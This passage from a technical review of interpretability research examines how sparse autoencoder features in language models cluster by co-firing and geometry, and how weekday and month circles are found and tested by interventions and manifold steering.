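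### Features that fire in the same documents

At the middle scale, Li and colleagues first grouped features by when they fire, without using their directions. They ran Gemma 2 2B on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large public collection of text and code, and used a layer 12 dictionary with 16,384 features and an L0 of 41, meaning about 41 features are active on each token. They split up to 1,024 tokens of each document into blocks of 256 and counted a feature as firing in a block if its activation exceeded 1 anywhere in it. Two features co-fire if both fire in the same block, even if they never fire on the same token, so the counts mostly reflect topic and type of text.

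The next step turns these counts into an affinity for each pair of features. Let m₁₁ be the number of blocks in which both fire, m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only the first or only the second fires, and m₀₀ the number in which neither does. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √[(m₁₁ + m₁₀)(m₀₁ + m₀₀)(m₁₁ + m₀₁)(m₁₀ + m₀₀)]

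Suppose that, in 1,000 blocks, one feature fires in 100, another fires in 50, and both fire together in 40. Then m₁₁ = 40, m₁₀ = 60, m₀₁ = 10 and m₀₀ = 890. The numerator is 35,600 − 600 = 35,000, the denominator is about 65,400, and φ is 0.54.

Li and colleagues compared phi with four other measures. Simple matching is the share of blocks in which the two features are both on or both off. Jaccard similarity is the number of blocks with both features on divided by the number with at least one on. The Dice score is twice the number with both on divided by the sum of the two features' counts, and the overlap coefficient is the number with both on divided by the count of the rarer feature. The table gives all five measures for the example above and for two invented pairs of independent features.

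| Blocks out of 1,000 (first, second, both) | Simple matching | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated: 100, 50, 40 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Independent and rare: 100, 50, 5 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Independent and frequent: 800, 800, 640 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Only phi is zero for both independent pairs. Jaccard, Dice and overlap are all at least as high for the frequent independent pair as for the associated one.

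*MetaSAEs* (2026) uses phi to test whether a new training method yields more atomic features, on the grounds that a change in firing rates alone cannot change phi. This holds for independent features, but phi between a parent feature and its child does depend on their firing rates. If the parent fires in 100 of 1,000 blocks and the child fires only where the parent does, phi is 0.69 when the child fires in 50 blocks and 0.21 when it fires in 5. Phi also can't distinguish two directly associated features from two that both depend on a third. Distinguishing them requires a joint model, such as an Ising model.

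Li and colleagues then applied spectral clustering, which treats the affinities as link strengths in a network and splits the network into groups with weak links between them. They call these groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for short texts and dialogue, such as chat logs and parliamentary proceedings, and one for scientific papers. The code and mathematics group appeared with all five measures.

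### How strong is the agreement with geometry?

To compare these groups with the decoder directions, Li and colleagues also clustered the features by the cosine similarity of those directions. They measured the agreement between the two groupings by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's co-firing group from its decoder direction and tested it on a held-out fifth of the features. The co-firing groups based on phi scored best on both tests.

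The adjusted mutual information was 954 standard deviations above the values obtained by shuffling the labels of the geometric groups. The classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above its accuracy with random directions in place of the decoder's.

The figure of 954 standard deviations is so large mainly because the dictionary is large. For two groups of equal size, shuffling the labels of 16,384 features gives an adjusted mutual information with a standard deviation of about 0.00006, so 954 standard deviations is a score of only 0.06. This fits the plots that Li and colleagues published in 2024. Two equal splits with that score agree on about 64% of features, compared with 50% by chance. With other numbers of groups, the score reached roughly 0.2. The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the number of features, so a dictionary twice as large with equally weak agreement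 would give a figure of about 1,900 standard deviations.

The classifier's result is more substantial, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for the groups) of about 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A feature's direction is therefore quite informative about the kind of document it fires in, even though clustering by cosine similarity mostly groups features in other ways. Pairs of features with a higher cosine similarity also tend to have a higher phi, more clearly at layer 12 than at layer 0.

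Both significance tests reject only the very weak hypothesis that co-firing and geometry are unrelated. The model may place related concepts close together, as in Prieto and colleagues' small networks. But feature splitting and absorption can also produce features that lie close together and fire in the same documents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained why the structure forms.

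*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a relation of similar size in an image model but described it very differently. The team trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2, a model that learns from unlabelled images and represents each image patch as a vector with 768 entries. Across pairs of features, the correlation between co-firing and the similarity of directions was 0.28, so one accounts for about 8% of the variance in the other. They concluded that co-firing shapes the geometry only weakly. A correlation and an adjusted mutual information are not directly comparable, but neither result suggests that co-firing determines most of how the features are arranged.

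Fel and colleagues also suggest that the method may build in some positive relation. Multiplying each pair of features' co-activation (the product of their activations, summed over all inputs) by the dot product of their directions, then summing over all pairs, including each feature paired with itself, gives the total squared length of the reconstructions, which is always positive. The self-pairs add a positive amount whatever the geometry, so the identity doesn't guarantee a positive relation between different features. It is still a good reason to want a stricter baseline than random directions.

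### The shape of the whole cloud

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues tested whether the cloud of decoder directions is round, like a sample from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. In a round cloud of this size, the first principal component would have only about a tenth more variance than the hundredth. In the real dictionaries, variance fell roughly as a power of the component's rank, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12, −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. With these exponents, the first component has about 8.7 times the variance of the hundredth at layer 12, and about three times at the other two layers.

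Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may act as a bottleneck that compresses information into fewer dimensions. The slope is weak evidence for this, because it depends on how the SAE distributes its features. If a concept splits into fifty features that share a direction, the feature cloud widens in that direction even though the model hasn't changed. Li and colleagues also found that variance falls off much more slowly for the activations than for the features.

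The uneven shape is also too mild to explain high cosines between particular features. If the layer 12 slope held for all 2,304 components, a typical cosine between unrelated directions would rise from about 0.02 to about 0.03.

Li and colleagues also estimated how clumped the points are. They used the distance from each point to its nearest neighbours to estimate the distribution's entropy, which is low when the points form dense clumps. A Gaussian has the highest possible entropy for a given covariance, so its entropy minus the estimate measures clustering beyond the overall shape. They call this difference the clustering entropy. They report that clustering is strongest in the middle layers, but also that clustering entropy is lowest there, which by their definition would mean the least clustering. The two statements would agree if the plotted quantity were the entropy itself. Even then,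 the measure would not show what the clumps consist of.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also reports an uneven shape in another dictionary. Judging by their encoder directions, about a quarter of its features lay mostly within a subspace that used a quarter of the dimensions. Each of those features fired on fewer than 100 different tokens, while some of the others fired on up to 1,000.

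In the DINOv2 dictionary, Fel and colleagues found more pairs of features with high cosine similarity than they would expect among random directions, and the variance was concentrated in fewer dimensions. Some pairs of features pointed in nearly opposite directions, such as those for white shirts and black shirts. An SAE needs two features to represent such an axis because activations can't be negative. Clustering by cosine similarity places the two as far apart as possible, although they lie on a single line and describe one property.

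Fel and colleagues also trained separate linear readouts to classify images, segment them into regions and estimate depth. For each task, they selected the 100 features that contributed most to the readout. The features in each set had more similar directions than random features and lay mostly in a low-dimensional subspace, especially for segmentation and depth. Many segmentation features fired along the outlines of objects and formed a tight cluster.

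The way the features were selected could produce part of this result. A feature contributes to a readout only if its direction aligns with the readout's weights, so features chosen for one readout will tend to align with each other. This effect should be strongest for tasks with few outputs. Consistent with this, classification has the most outputs and drew on the broadest set of features. The comparison with random features does not control for this effect.

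Fel and colleagues' own account describes the geometry using landmarks instead of directions. A patch might be a mixture of several animal landmarks, close to "rabbit", plus a mixture of colour landmarks, close to "brown". Attention makes this plausible, because each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the model adds the heads' outputs together. But every transformer has such heads, and Fel and colleagues say only that their measurements are compatible with the account, not that they prove it.

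### Groups that fire on the same token

Grouping features that fire within the same block of 256 tokens picks out topics. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom wanted to find features that might work together as a unit, so they counted two features as co-firing only when both fired on the same token. They linked pairs by Jaccard similarity and removed weak links until no connected group had more than 200 features. Most features in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B ended up alone, and the remaining groups were smaller in larger dictionaries.

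One group of features in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "of" in expressions of quantity. Feature 12257 fires in all of these expressions, and when it fires alone it marks a strict "one of". Feature 15441 joins it for "some of", and feature 12649 joins it for "all of". All three fire on "most of". As the "some" feature weakens and the "all" feature strengthens, the text shifts from "many of" to "almost all of". Each feature has a sensible label, but the quantity depends on their relative strengths, so the group covers a continuous range that no single feature describes.

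Other groups seem to reflect ambiguity. In GPT-2 small, one feature fires on "how" in questions and another on "how" expressing degree, as in "how difficult this issue is". Both fire on cases in between, such as "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement.

Clarke and colleagues call these groups subspaces, but they plotted the features' activations, not their decoder directions, and did not test the groups by intervention. They also picked the Gemma examples by looking through groups of five to seven features for interpretable ones. A group of number words shows that co-firing can miss a geometrically related feature. The group covers "two" to "ten" but lacks the feature for "one", which rarely fires with the others even though it aligns more closely than any of them with a probe trained to detect number words.

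### How stable are sets of active features?

Grouping features by co-firing assumes that related inputs activate largely the same features. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by adding adjectives to nouns. If features combine like items in a bag, "yellow shovel" should activate the features for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". SAEs with enough features came close to this on synthetic data built from independent concepts. The features active on a combined input matched the union of the sets active on each part alone, with scores mostly between 0.8 and 1.

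Real language models behaved differently. Bolik and colleagues put 200 nouns into the sentence "This is a …" and added up to five adjectives to each. They compared the features active on the noun with and without the adjectives. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original features switched off, and more switched off as they added adjectives. The trend was similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In TopK SAEs some loss is unavoidable, because each new active feature must displace another, but other types of SAE lost features too.

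They considered two explanations from earlier work. Interference between overlapping directions seemed too weak to explain the size and pattern of the loss. If absorption were the cause, Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, should show clearly less loss, but they showed much the same amount. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. Most of these had encoder readings near zero where they disappeared, so the new context had removed their signal without strongly opposing it.

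Some of the loss may come from the mistaken assumption that an adjective only adds information, rather than from a fault in the SAE. In "This is a shovel", the noun directly follows "a", and a feature that detects nouns immediately after an article should switch off when "yellow" comes between them. In either case, a group of features identified from millions of tokens may be only partly active on a given prompt, so an attribution graph for "yellow shovel" could lack many of the nodes in a graph for "shovel".

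## The weekday circle: finding a concept that needs two dimensions

Features that fire together may describe a single concept or several concepts that often occur together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a way to tell these cases apart and applied it to groups of features with similar decoder directions. In GPT-2 small and the open model Mistral 7B, they found groups that place the days of the week or the months of the year on a circle, in calendar order. They showed that moving an activation to another point on such a circle changes a model's answers to questions about dates.

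### When a concept cannot be split

A concept that seems to fill a plane might really be two concepts with one dimension each. To rule this out, Engels and colleagues defined when a concept is reducible. Let f be the vector that represents the concept on the inputs where it is active. Rotate and shift the axes in any way, then divide the coordinates of f into two parts, a and b. The concept is reducible if some choice of axes makes it one of the following:

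- **Separable**, meaning that a and b are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- **A mixture**, meaning that b is exactly zero on some share w of the inputs: p(a, b) = w·p(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·q(a, b). Here δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0, and q describes the remaining inputs, which share no points with the first group.

Latitude and longitude could be separable. A model always needs both to locate a city, but they are two concepts if neither helps to predict the other. The breed of a dog could be a mixture, with one coordinate per breed and only one in use at a time. A concept is irreducible if it is neither separable nor a mixture under any choice of axes, and an irreducible concept with two or more dimensions is a multi-dimensional concept.

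Engels and colleagues then rewrote the superposition hypothesis to allow for such concepts:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

The columns of each matrix V span the subspace of one concept, and the vector f holds the concept's coordinates in that subspace, or zeros when the concept is absent. The subspaces are nearly perpendicular, so any unit vector from one has a dot product of at most a small δ with any unit vector from another. The new version keeps dependent directions together in one subspace, because breaking a multi-dimensional concept into single directions would leave them dependent on each other in unknown ways.

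Engels and colleagues proved that an exponentially large number of such subspaces still fits into the residual stream, but fewer fit when each has more dimensions. Suppose two planes each have two perpendicular basis vectors, and every basis vector of one has a dot product of δ with every basis vector of the other. The diagonals of the two planes then have a dot product of 2δ. To keep the overlap between planes within δ, the same limit as for single directions, the dot products between their basis vectors must be halved to δ/2. The number of nearly perpendicular vectors in d dimensions grows like e^(Cdδ²) for some constant C, so halving δ divides the exponent by four. This gives only a lower bound on the number of planes, well below the upper bound. If the actual number is close to the lower bound, training should strongly favor giving each concept as few dimensions as possible.

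Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, include noise in their statement of the hypothesis and limit how many concepts can be active at once. They assume fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) active concepts, where μ is the largest overlap between subspaces, so that a method can recover the right subspaces. An overlap of 0.1 would allow only five active concepts. The Gemma 2 2B dictionary that Li and colleagues clustered has about 41 active features per token. If each were a separate concept, μ would have to be below about 0.012, which is less than the typical overlap between two random directions in that model. The assumption makes proofs possible, but real activations probably don't meet it.

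### Two measures of reducibility

Real activations never satisfy the definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the two conditions with scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b), where I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

Mutual information is the number of bits that one part provides about the other, and is zero if they are independent. Consider four equally likely points at the corners of a square. With the axes parallel to the sides, one coordinate gives no information about the other, so the mutual information is 0. With the axes along the diagonals, it is 1 bit. The index is the minimum over all rotations of the axes, which is 0 here, so the square is separable. A model that placed the four seasons at the corners of a square would fail this test, even though the seasons form a cycle.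 Seven points on a circle pass, because independent coordinates would arrange the points in a rectangular grid, and seven points can form a grid only if they are all in a row.

The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line (or, in more dimensions, around a flat surface):

M_ε(f) = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²] )

The vector v and the number c set the line's position. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so the band extends on each side of the line by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from it. With ten equally common dog breeds, any one breed's coordinate is zero for the other nine, so the index is 0.9. For points spread evenly around a circle, the band that contains the most points lies just inside the edge and holds about 22% of them.

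For seven equally common points on the circle, the index is 2/7, or 0.29, because a line can pass through two of them. For the same reason, a literal reading of the definition would count these points as a mixture. The index is more useful here because it puts them much closer to a circle than to the dog breeds.

In the conference version of their paper, Engels and colleagues (2025) report a mixture index of 0.475 and a separability index of 0.95 bits for the weekday group in GPT-2. The mixture index is well above 0.29, perhaps because some days are more common than others and weak activations cluster near the centre. Both scores are still better than those of typical groups.

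### From a dictionary to a circle

An SAE has no feature with two dimensions, so it must use several ordinary features to represent a plane. The sparsity penalty favours a larger set of features spread around the plane over two perpendicular ones that fire together, for the same reason that it favours absorption. Neighbouring features in such a set have similar directions, which suggests a way to search for them:

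1. Link every pair of decoder directions whose cosine exceeds a threshold, and take the connected components as clusters. Two features belong to the same cluster if a chain of links joins them.
2. Run the SAE on a large amount of text and reconstruct each activation from the features of one cluster only, leaving out all the others. Skip tokens on which no feature in the cluster fires.
3. Apply PCA to these partial reconstructions. Plot the leading components and look for shapes, or compute the two indices for each plane.

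Suppose a dictionary has one feature for each day of the week, with the seven directions evenly spaced in a plane. Each direction has a cosine of 0.62 with its nearest neighbours, −0.22 with the next pair and −0.90 with the farthest pair. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the links between neighbours. These connect Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and so on around the week, so all seven features form one cluster, including pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A threshold of 0.7 would separate all seven features. With only five features around the circle, neighbours would have a cosine of 0.31, so even a threshold of 0.5 would separate them.

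The second step shows how the features combine. If the Tuesday feature fires at strength 1 and the Wednesday feature at 0.5, their sum lies about a third of the way from Tuesday to Wednesday. A plot of the seven decoder directions alone would omit such points. A commenter on Mendel's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) checked the features in GPT-2 and found that they tend to fire on several days with different strengths. The calendar order was visible in the decoder directions, but much clearer in the reconstructions.

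Engels and colleagues tried the method on synthetic data with two circles in perpendicular planes, where each point lay on one circle or the other. They trained an SAE with 64 features and grouped the features into two clusters. Each cluster's features spanned one plane, and the partial reconstructions recovered both circles almost exactly. This was an easy case because the circles never occurred together and the number of clusters was known.

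They also argued that clustering with a threshold T makes the clusters' subspaces nearly perpendicular, with overlaps of about T at most. But a threshold of 0.5 guarantees little, because by the earlier calculation for two planes, the planes can overlap by nearly 1, and so almost share a direction, even when their basis vectors overlap by just under 0.5. The clusters are therefore only candidates for separate concepts.

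For Mistral, they linked each of 65,536 features at layer 8 to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5. This gave about 2,700 clusters of between 2 and 1,000 features. The number of neighbours made little difference, but too low a threshold merged everything into one cluster and too high a threshold left every feature on its own. The weekday cluster appeared over a fairly wide range of thresholds in between. For GPT-2, they used spectral clustering to sort about 25,000 features at layer 7 into 1,000 clusters.

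### The circles and the cone

In GPT-2, three clusters formed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral, where related words appeared in sensible places, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

For days and months, the circle appears in the second and third principal components. The first component measures intensity, and the radius of the circle grows with it. The points therefore lie on a cone, with weak activations near the tip and strong ones farther out. Plotting the second and third components gives a view down the cone's axis.

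A response to this work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives a reason to expect such a shape. If a concept's strength scales its vector, each point on the circle traces a ray from the origin as the strength varies, and all the rays meet at zero. The response also distinguishes being one-dimensional from behaving linearly, which the phrase "linear representation" had combined. A concept that needs more than one dimension can still behave linearly, in that it can be scaled and added to other concepts.

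The cone also makes the cluster easier to find. Suppose each of the seven directions has a component along a shared axis that is h times as long as its component in the plane. A cosine of c in the flat circle then becomes (h² + c)/(h² + 1). If intensities are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, intensity is the leading principal component only when h² exceeds 2. At h² = 2, the three cosines are 0.87, 0.59 and 0.37 instead of 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90, so most pairs of days would pass the threshold of 0.5 without a chain.

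Features for related words might be similar and share a subspace for many reasons, and Mendel argued that the important finding is their order. Seven points can go around a circle in 360 orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, so the days would be in calendar order by chance about once in 360 cases. For the twelve months, the figure is about one in 20 million. Even after allowing for the many plots the team inspected, chance is not a plausible explanation for the months. The order could still come from patterns in the training text, as it did in Prieto and colleagues' small networks.

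### Why so few other examples?

Engels and colleagues found the circles by eye, then checked whether the two indices could have identified them. For each GPT-2 cluster, they averaged each index over the planes formed by successive principal components and multiplied the separability index by 1 minus the mixture index. Among the 1,000 clusters, days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Three clusters chosen at random would all land in the top 28 about once in 50,000 tries, so the indices clearly favour the known circles. They are less reliable for finding new ones. Another way of combining them ranked days 8th and years 12th, but months 105th.

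Some high-scoring clusters had no obvious interpretation. One possible reason is that the team estimated mutual information by sorting points into a grid of 1,600 cells. This method overestimates mutual information when there are few points, which could push small clusters up the ranking.

The team inspected about 500 clusters in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral. In Mistral, only the clusters for days and months were clearly interesting. One team member later listed a dozen GPT-2 clusters that might have some structure. Apart from the circles, most of these either varied along a single line, such as numbers ordered by value, or contrasted two options, such as "left" and "right".

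Engels and colleagues could not say why they found so few multidimensional concepts. They may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, the concepts may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may have missed them, or few may exist. Their method favours shapes that are easy to recognise in two dimensions, and Mendel pointed out that earlier work on modular addition had prepared researchers to notice circles.

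*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) later reported that cosine similarity between decoder vectors failed to recover known groups for colours, days and temperatures, which suggests that clustering may miss some groups. Engels's team had also tried Jaccard similarity, one measure of how often features fire together, but found no interesting clusters.

SAEs probably don't often cover such shapes densely with features. If an SAE used a great many features for one circle, each would have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction, but *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that few features in language-model dictionaries have such a neighbour. Circles made from a handful of features could still exist, because even seven evenly spaced features would have a cosine similarity of only 0.62 with their neighbours.

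### Changing the day inside the model

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every starting day or month and every duration up to a full cycle. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored higher than the others.

| Model | Days correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
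|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has clear circles for both days and months but does no better than guessing, so having a circle doesn't show that a model can do the task. Of Mistral's 18 mistakes on the weekday task, 13 were one day too early. It was wrong on all seven prompts that asked for the day seven days later, where the answer is the starting day.

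Mistral and Llama also place the starting day or month on a circle while they process these prompts. To intervene on that circle, Engels and colleagues trained a circular probe on the activations at the day's token. They kept only the five leading principal components and looked for the linear map P that best sends each day to its place on a circle:

P = argmin Σ ‖PWx − circle(α)‖², where circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

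The matrix W projects the activation x onto the five components, and α is the number of the day, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. The probe for months uses 12 in place of 7. Limiting the probe to five components reduces overfitting, because with enough dimensions a linear map could place seven averages on a circle in any order, regardless of how they are arranged in the model.

To change the day to α′, they replaced the whole activation at that token with

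x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − PWx̄)

where x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts and P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, converts a point in the plane back into the five components. The new activation is average in every respect except its position in the plane. If the prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and α′ stands for Thursday, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday. They tested every prompt with every other starting day or month, making 294 interventions for days and 1,584 for months in each model.

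The measure of success was the original answer's logit (the model's raw score for a token) minus the new answer's. A negative difference means that the model now scores the new answer higher. In the early layers, setting the position on the circle worked almost as well as copying the entire activation from a prompt with the other day. The effect disappeared after about layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the final token and the activation at the day's original token no longer affects the answer.

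The circle intervention also usually outperformed a patch that copied all five leading components from the other prompt, although the circle's plane lies within those components and so carries no more information than they do. The difference probably comes from other traces of the original day in the rest of the activation, which the patch left unchanged and the circle intervention replaced with averages.

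In a further test on Mistral, Engels and colleagues moved the activation to points throughout the plane, up to twice the circle's radius from the centre. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, so the day seems to be encoded in the direction from the centre. Large steering moves like these are weaker evidence of what the model normally does.

### Using the plane from the SAE

The circular probe was fitted to the task's own prompts, so a stronger test of the SAE result uses the plane from the weekday cluster, which came from general text. Engels and colleagues projected Mistral's layer 8 activations onto this plane, fitted a circle within it, and repeated the intervention. They also tried the layer 8 probes at nearby layers. The table shows the average logit difference, where lower is better.

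| Probe fitted at layer 8 | Used at layer 8 | Used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Circular probe on the five leading components | −2.58 | 0.03 |
| Circular probe in the SAE's plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, the average differences correspond to odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer for the ordinary probe and 7 to 1 for the SAE's plane. At layer 6, the ordinary probe had no useful effect, while the SAE's plane worked slightly better than it had at layer 8. The ordinary probe may have relied on details of the layer 8 activations that are different at layer 6. These results are the study's best evidence that clustering an SAE's features can find a plane that affects the model's answers, although they cover only one concept in one model.

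### What the interventions establish

The interventions show that two coordinates are sufficient to specify the starting day, because changing them changes the answer even when everything else at that token is set to its average. The interventions don't show that the coordinates are necessary, since the model might also store the day elsewhere in the activation. Engels and colleagues set the rest of the activation to its average because such backup copies could interfere. Testing necessity would require removing the plane while leaving everything else intact.

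Sufficiency also doesn't show that the model uses the circular arrangement to do the arithmetic. Any seven distinct points in a plane could identify the days, and later layers could look up the answer for each combination of day and duration. If the model instead added angles, the spacing and order of the points would matter. Changing one day to another doesn't distinguish between these methods, because both methods would give the same new answer.

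The interventions also don't test irreducibility, which Engels and colleagues define by the statistics of the activations. They considered a definition based on interventions, under which a subspace represents something if swapping its contents between any two prompts also swaps the answers. The dimension of the smallest such subspace would be the number of dimensions the model needs for the task. They preferred the statistical definition because it doesn't require choosing a set of prompts, so it can be used to search a whole dictionary.

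Plots showed that "very early" and "very late" moved a day towards its neighbours, which Engels and colleagues took as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that time of day lies almost entirely outside the weekday plane. Models may not use the circle for arithmetic either, since Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents months on a circle but calculates with them by ordinary base-10 addition.

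## The weekday circle: is it continuous, and does the model compute with it?

Engels and colleagues' interventions on the weekday circle do not establish whether the arc from Monday to Tuesday represents the hours in between or nothing at all. They also do not establish whether later layers calculate by rotating around the circle or only read off the day.

### The case for a continuous circle

Engels and colleagues plotted the SAE clusters and found the days at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. To see whether activations could fall in the gaps, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very late on Monday" and plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane defined by the day names alone. The added words moved each day's activation towards the next or previous day.

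Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed case in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and took the layer 28 activation at the last position, just before the model answers. They averaged the activations over all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. This curve is their estimate of the manifold, the line on which activations for the days of the week lie.

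They drew a second curve through the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The distance between two outputs p and q is

d(p, q) = √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ))

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs that share no probability. Suppose the model gives the right day 90% and each neighbouring day 5%. Outputs for answers one day apart are then at distance 0.76, those two days apart at 0.97, and the rest at 1. So the few per cent that spill onto neighbouring days are enough to arrange the outputs in a ring.

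Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for days and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between the activations correlated less well with distances along the output curve, at 0.89 for days and 0.53 for months. For days, though, the correlation will be near 1 whenever both curves pass through the seven points in the same order with roughly even spacing, so we can infer little from it about the curves between those points.

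The steering experiment does test those stretches. For each pair of days, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with each of 50 points on a path from one day to the other, either in a straight line or along the curve. Along the curve, probability passed through the days in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, whereas on the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Steering along the curve also kept the outputs closer to the output curve, with an average distance of 0.34 against 0.93 for the straight line with days, and 0.36 against 1.09 with months (this distance is related to the one above, but logarithmic). They then searched for activations that would produce a given path along the output curve. The paths they found followed the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

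In a summary of the work, Wurgaft, Rager and Kowal stress that the two shapes did not have to match, since a path through activation space could have produced messy, unrelated changes in the output. That is true in general, but the match is less surprising at layer 28 of 32, where the activation at the answer position is already close to a list of output scores. A point partway between "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" should then give an output partway between them, whether or not the model ever produces such a point itself.

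### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues drew the curve in the same way but steered much earlier. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train.", they changed the activation on the day's name at layer 2 and read the result at the full stop. They avoided arithmetic questions in their main test because such questions force the model to name a day. In Llama 3.1 8B, the seven day names receive 74% of the probability after an arithmetic question and 2% at the end of the ordinary sentences.

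As they moved around the ring at a constant speed, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, like a staircase with seven steps. This contrast grew with each additional layer between the steering and the reading. At layer 28 the response was smoother, in line with Wurgaft and colleagues' result. Both patterns also appeared on the arithmetic questions, so the two teams' results differ because of where they steered, not which prompts they used.

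They also measured how sensitive the model is to small changes at each point. Earlier work had found that models tend to damp small changes to the kinds of activation that occur on real text, and to react strongly in the regions between them, so a point of low sensitivity may be a natural state. They measured sensitivity by the overall size (the root of the sum of squared entries) of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that shows how much every coordinate at layer 28 changes when a coordinate at layer 2 changes slightly. This size had seven minima, one at each day. They extended inwards and outwards from the ring, so a map of the plane looked like a wheel with seven spokes.

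The table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days, for changes in all directions together and in three specific directions.

| Model | All directions | Along the ring | Towards or away from the centre | Random direction off the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.12 | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

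The large ratios are for movement along the ring, where they reflect the same staircase pattern. The ratios for other directions are better evidence of whether points on the arcs are unnatural, and they are modest in Llama and absent in GPT-2 XL. Part of the effect also comes from the output scores of the day names. When Gupta and colleagues removed those tokens from the output, the seven peaks shrank but did not vanish.

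### What might lie between two days

Low sensitivity is indirect evidence, so Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would put an activation on an arc between two weekdays. Time of day is the obvious candidate. If the circle tracked time continuously through the 168-hour week, each hour would cover about 2.1 degrees, and 11 p.m. would sit nearly 24 degrees past noon of the same day.

They gave Llama sentences such as "It was 11 pm on Monday," covering 22 clock hours and all seven days. The hour shifted the activation in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, or about three hours if the full circle represents a week. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size to those caused by the hour. The hour was easy to find outside the weekday plane, where 99.8% of the variation between hours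 lay, mostly along a single direction.

A steering test then checked which of these the model uses. The prompts stopped just before a time, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". If the arc encodes time of day, moving the activation on "Wednesday" halfway to a neighbouring day should change the predicted time by twelve hours. It changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same length along the direction that separates "late" from "early", with its component along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign of the push. This is the strongest result in the study because it shows that the test can detect a time signal and that the ring does not carry one.

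Another candidate is uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." with five degrees of preference between the two days, and read layer 28 at the full stop. If the model averaged two days two steps apart, an even preference would put the activation on the spoke of the day between them, at 62% of the ring's radius. Instead, the activations stayed near the spoke of one of the two named days and moved inwards. For pairs two days apart, the average radius fell from 56% of the ring's radius to 43% as the preference became even, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed.

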